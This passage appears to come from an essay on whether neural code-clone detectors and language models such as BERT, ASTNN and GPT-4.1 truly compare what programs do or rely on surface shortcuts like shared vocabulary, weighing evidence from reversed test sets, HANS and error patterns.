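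The evidence is against that bigger claim. Shah and colleagues' networks learned the complex features once the simple one was gone, and DeBERTa avoided a shortcut that BERT had learned from the same labels. Contrastive training raised CodeBERT's accuracy on SemanticCloneBench from chance level to 85 percent, and recent language models judge the equivalence of short programs almost perfectly. BERT got 0 percent of the subject and object swaps right in McCoy and colleagues' first test, although they point out that it can match verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. A clone detector may likewise fail because it doesn't use information that it represents.

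A good score on new tasks is only weak evidence that a detector has learned to compare what programs do. In the two-feature example, a learner that uses vocabulary would score 95 percent on any new task where vocabulary was as informative as before. The imaginary sorter, which never compares programs, improved as much as ASTNN did when given more training tasks.

Geirhos and colleagues advise against crediting a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut can adequately explain its results. They adapt this rule from Morgan's Canon in animal psychology. As an example, they describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by the colour of its walls but were smelling the paint.

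The rule requires whoever claims the higher ability to prove it, but it doesn't prove that the shortcut is the true explanation. The linear model on token sets matched ASTNN on BigCloneBench, but ASTNN turned out to use more than a set of tokens when both models were applied to OJClone.

Stronger evidence would come from pairs where the suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. In the reversed dataset, for example, judging pairs by vocabulary gives a score of 5 percent, while judging them by behaviour gives 93 percent. But a good score on such a test rules out only the shortcuts that the test reverses. A model can easily use a different one, as BERT's trouble with passives shows.

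### Beyond surface patterns, by degree or by kind

The claim that a model "generalises beyond surface patterns" may mean that it handles larger surface changes than other models do, or that it works differently, by tracking what the code computes.

One argument for treating the difference between surface and semantic features as a matter of degree is that it is hard to draw a line between them. Variable names are clearly surface features. Library calls, statement order and data flow reveal progressively more about behaviour, but each can still mislead. Even running two programs on 16 inputs only shows whether they agree on those inputs. Rice's theorem rules out a perfect detector, so every detector and every programmer must get some cases wrong.

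Progress has often been gradual too. ASTNN's F1 on new OJClone problems rose steadily as its training covered more tasks, and Marty and colleagues' networks used a mixture of features while switching from one to another. On this view, the useful question is how much two programs can differ before the detector fails, which researchers can measure.

The argument for a difference in kind is that some rules can't improve beyond a certain point. The linear model must treat two methods as identical if they contain the same set of tokens, even if one copies a file in the wrong direction. More training pairs can't change that. Average scores can also hide total failure on one kind of input. A network that labels every HANS pair as entailment scores 50 percent, which looks like partial success, but it gets every misleading pair wrong.

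The 100 copies of BERT offer some direct evidence of such a divide. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes two groups among them, one that used grammar to some extent and one that treated sentences much like unordered bags of words. The two groups' weights lie in separate low-loss regions, so blending a network from one group with one from the other gives a worse network than either. This suggests the groups had found different solutions to the same task. But the copies' scores on misleading word-order pairs ranged from 5 to 55 percent, so even the better group applied grammar unreliably.

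The pattern of errors can help separate the two readings. A model that works out what programs do should have trouble with programs that are hard to follow, whether or not they look alike. OpenAI's o4-mini came close to this pattern, doing much worse on difficult contest problems but about as well across programming languages as within one. By contrast, GPT-4.1 missed more clones when their syntax trees were less similar.

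The same models can also rank differently under the two readings. Suppose a model follows a program line by line, with a 1 percent chance of a mistake on each line. It would get through a 100-line program without a mistake only 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and might well score below a detector that matches vocabulary. Judged by degree, it would be the worse model on that test, even though it is the only one of the two whose answers depend on what the program does.
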